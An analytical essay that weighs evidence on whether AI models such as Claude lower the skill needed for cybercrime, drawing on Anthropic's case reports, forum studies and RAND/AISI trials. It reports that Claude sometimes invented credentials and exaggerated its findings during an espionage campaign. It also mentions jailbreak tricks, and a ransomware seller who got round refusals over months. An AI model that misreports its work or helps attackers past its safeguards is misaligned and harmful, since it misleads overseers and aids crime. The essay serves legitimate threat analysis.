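|---|---|
| Novices can do what once took training | Ransomware seller (GTG-5004); North Korean remote workers |
| Skilled people can do more, or do it faster | Data extortion; operation against Vietnam; Russian-speaking malware developer; stealer log analysis; carding store |
| People can deceive others in a language they write badly | Romance scam bot |
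| Nothing about skill | North Korean malware campaign (no prompts sent); synthetic identity service (account mostly copied from another case) |

None of them could show that cybercrime as a whole is changing, because Anthropic picked ten cases and didn't count the rest.

Klein's best-known remark on the subject describes an expert who no longer needs colleagues, though it's easy to remember as a warning about beginners. Field (2025) quoted him on the data extortion case in *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, an article The Verge published on the same day as Anthropic's report. Klein began "If you're a sophisticated actor" and went on to say that one person using AI agents can now do what might have taken a team of such actors.

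Klein did talk about beginners in the same interview, when discussing the North Korean workers. He said North Korea usually tries to use people who have been to college, have IT experience or can communicate in English, but his team was now seeing people who couldn't code and knew little English "just asking Claude to do everything". If he's right, this is at least as striking as the case of GTG-5004. But the workers' daily work was ordinary programming for an employer, so their case suggests that Claude could do a programmer's work well enough for them to keep the job, which is different from doing a hacker's work.

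By November 2025, Klein had estimated that an espionage campaign run through Claude would otherwise have taken about ten people, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the campaign still needed a human operator. People had built the software that directed Claude, which Klein called the hardest part, and they checked its findings at several points because Claude sometimes invented credentials or exaggerated what it had found. A novice would have struggled to build the software and check the findings.

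### What could the criminals have done without AI?

To measure uplift, you need to know what the same person would have achieved without AI but with the other help available to them, because criminals have been buying and copying each other's tools for decades. GTG-5004's customers, for example, never needed to know how to write ransomware. They could already rent it from somebody else, and may have been able to find leaked code for free.

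GTG-5004 therefore overcame the barrier to *selling* ransomware. Without Claude, the seller might have given up, hired a programmer, or put a new name on someone else's program. If the seller would have given up, Claude added a supplier to a market that already had plenty, and the buyers might otherwise have bought from someone else. Anthropic's evidence doesn't show which of these would have happened.

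Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, raised the same problem about the November campaign. CyberScoop reported that she credited Anthropic for disclosing it but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont was harsher, writing that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Klein responded to a related complaint, that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack, by saying that it shares them privately. That may well help its partners catch the attackers, but it still leaves the public unable to judge how much the attackers needed AI.

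*Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that most cybercriminals are followers who have little reason to redesign malware that still works. According to Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025), the security firm ReliaQuest found that 80% of the ransomware-as-a-service groups it observes offer "automation or other AI tools" on their platforms. This doesn't show that those groups used AI to write their ransomware, because the figure includes ordinary automation and covers only what the groups offer their customers.

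### What do criminals say to each other?

Forum discussions are a better guide to ordinary criminals than a handful of cases. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it). They collected 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

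They read 3,203 of these closely. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, drew another 300 across topics, and used a language model to pick out the other 2,603 as discussions of vibe coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions to become familiar with the communities.

They found little sign that AI was helping novices get started. Beginners got less from it than from the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. People who could program used it much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets, to fix errors and save time. One user warned that without a basic grasp of code, you won't know which part broke and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. Anthropic believes GTG-5004 managed to do roughly that, getting AI to fix code without a basic grasp of it.

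Another user posted instructions for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to get a well-known crypter past Windows' built-in antivirus. A more experienced member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, threat analysts could finish their day's work in an hour. GTG-5004 also sold a crypter, but without test results it's hard to know whether it deserved the same criticism.

Criminals had also advertised chatbots with no safety restrictions, such as WormGPT. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one such product eventually admitted that anyone could do as well with ChatGPT and a well-known trick for getting round its restrictions. By late 2024 these tricks stopped working sooner, and users complained that they rarely lasted more than a week. Hughes and colleagues are openly sceptical of AI companies, but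 they concluded that the companies' safeguards were doing some good.

Their explanation is that programming was never the main obstacle. Most cybercriminals use other people's code, and whether they make money depends more on finding customers, avoiding bans and cashing out. The researchers saw the biggest changes in schemes that criminals had already largely automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some kinds of romance scam. The Telegram bot in Anthropic's report fits this pattern rather well. Some scammers complained of losing victims because lonely people were talking to AI companions instead.

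Hughes and colleagues added data up to 10 July 2026 and found that large numbers of forum members had taken up Claude for programming from January. But the finding about novices held. Beginners were still complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of Claude, and many people who did finish a program couldn't make money from it.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Hughes and colleagues read 575 threads from this period, 548 of which a language model had selected. They had warned that threads chosen this way in the earlier sample gave a "wholly misleading" impression when taken alone, because they overrepresented long discussions of vibe coding. The same bias would exaggerate how much forum members talk about programming with AI, but it's less clear whether it would make beginners look more or less successful than they are.

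A bigger limitation is that the study covers only forums anyone can join. It leaves out invitation-only groups and criminals who talk only in private, and a beginner who has found a profitable use for Claude has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if beginners were succeeding with AI, somebody would be selling guides and tools to the rest, as has happened with earlier methods. I find this fairly persuasive as an argument against a widespread change, but it wouldn't rule out a few dozen people like GTG-5004.

 

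The study could also have missed GTG-5004. The seller was advertising during the period the study covers, but a keyword search might not find a thread selling AI-written ransomware if the thread doesn't mention AI.

### What do Anthropic's later data add?

Anthropic's own figures seem at first to contradict the forums. In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill was part of the score, but its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that skill accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

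The least skilled actors also used nearly as many attack techniques as the most skilled, averaging about 16 compared with about 20, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. That alone doesn't show that skill hardly matters any more.

The scoring method makes that conclusion unreliable. It gives a beginner who has Claude do everything a higher mark for Claude's contribution than an expert who asks for a little help. This would weaken the link between skill and risk even if experts were doing far more damage. The choice of accounts probably has a similar effect, because beginners who failed are less likely to have been investigated or to have left enough detail for the study. There's also no figure from before AI to compare with, and unskilled criminals could already use many techniques then by buying good tools.

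Guru and colleagues designed the score to measure how concerning a case is, not whether the attack worked, so working malware with no known victim can still score high. The rise from 33% to 56% in accounts with at least a medium score therefore doesn't show that more crimes succeeded.

Guru and colleagues observed that, in the second half of the year, more low- and mid-skilled actors were using Claude during live operations as well as to prepare for them. This would be good evidence that novices can do more than before, but the study doesn't say how many of these actors there were. Over the whole year, 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, as GTG-5004 did, and only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

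Three months later, Anthropic made the claim about skill without hedging, in the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The text below it is mostly about labour and tools. Anthropic argues that individuals can now sustain campaigns against many victims, when a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. That could be true even if all of those individuals were experts.

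The case that best supports the claim that AI lowers the skill needed for cybercrime is GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone, the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented WordPress flaw to take over at least four websites, with Claude helping to develop and debug the attack. The hacktivist also had AI agents extract about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform, and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

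Anthropic says that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced threats, but it gives no evidence of what the hacktivist in this case could do before using AI. The hacktivist also built a custom scanner to find other people's AI access keys. Claude may have written the scanner too, or the hacktivist may already have been a good programmer.

The other cases are weaker evidence that AI lowers the skill needed. One affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. However, Anthropic describes these criminals as "advanced threat actors". The Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI agents search network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The two students weren't novices,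 since they were studying computer engineering and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

### What happens when researchers test it?

A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison by giving some people AI, giving similar people none, and setting them all the same tasks. The research organisation RAND ran one for the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish.

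AI made surprisingly little difference. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains with or without it, and most of the measured effects were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

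An 18-point increase would matter a lot if it were real. Splitting 157 people by both skill and access to AI leaves fairly small groups, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. A curious beginner could become a criminal this way, even if AI doesn't get them through a difficult attack at first.

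Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI. Half had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. GTG-5004 met many refusals too, but had months to get around them. The trial is also a poor match for that case because it tested breaking into systems, while GTG-5004 was writing software for other people to use.

A hacking competition showed the opposite pattern. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams (87) completed at least one challenge, against 46% of the others (441). But according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the best teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. Nobody assigned AI to teams at random, so those using it may have differed in other ways, such as how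 seriously they took the competition. RAND's trial is better evidence on who benefits more, although the difference it found between novices and technical participants is uncertain.

Both results may already be out of date. RAND researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, running the newer Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and mostly failed the harder ones. The researchers put no real knowledge of hacking into their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

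This is much stronger evidence about novices than anything Anthropic published in August 2025. But no novices took part, so Sperisen and colleagues are inferring that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. The challenges were also exercises, with a weakness to find and nobody defending the system. A real attacker has to choose a target, go unnoticed and make money from the break-in.

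That probably explains much of the disagreement with the forums, where beginners were still complaining that AI was no use without expertise in the same months. RAND measured whether an AI agent could carry out an attack on a system known to be vulnerable, while Hughes and colleagues looked at whether people were managing to use AI in a criminal business, so both can be right. The forum posts may also be out of date, and the beginners who have worked out how to use agents may not be posting about it.

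As a general statement about novices, Anthropic's claim went further than the evidence supported in August 2025, though newer models have been bringing it closer to being true. GTG-5004 was using models from 2025 or earlier, which gave the novices in RAND's trial an uncertain advantage on the easiest tasks and almost none on the hard ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity task AI can reliably complete on its own had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. Newer models then beat that projection.
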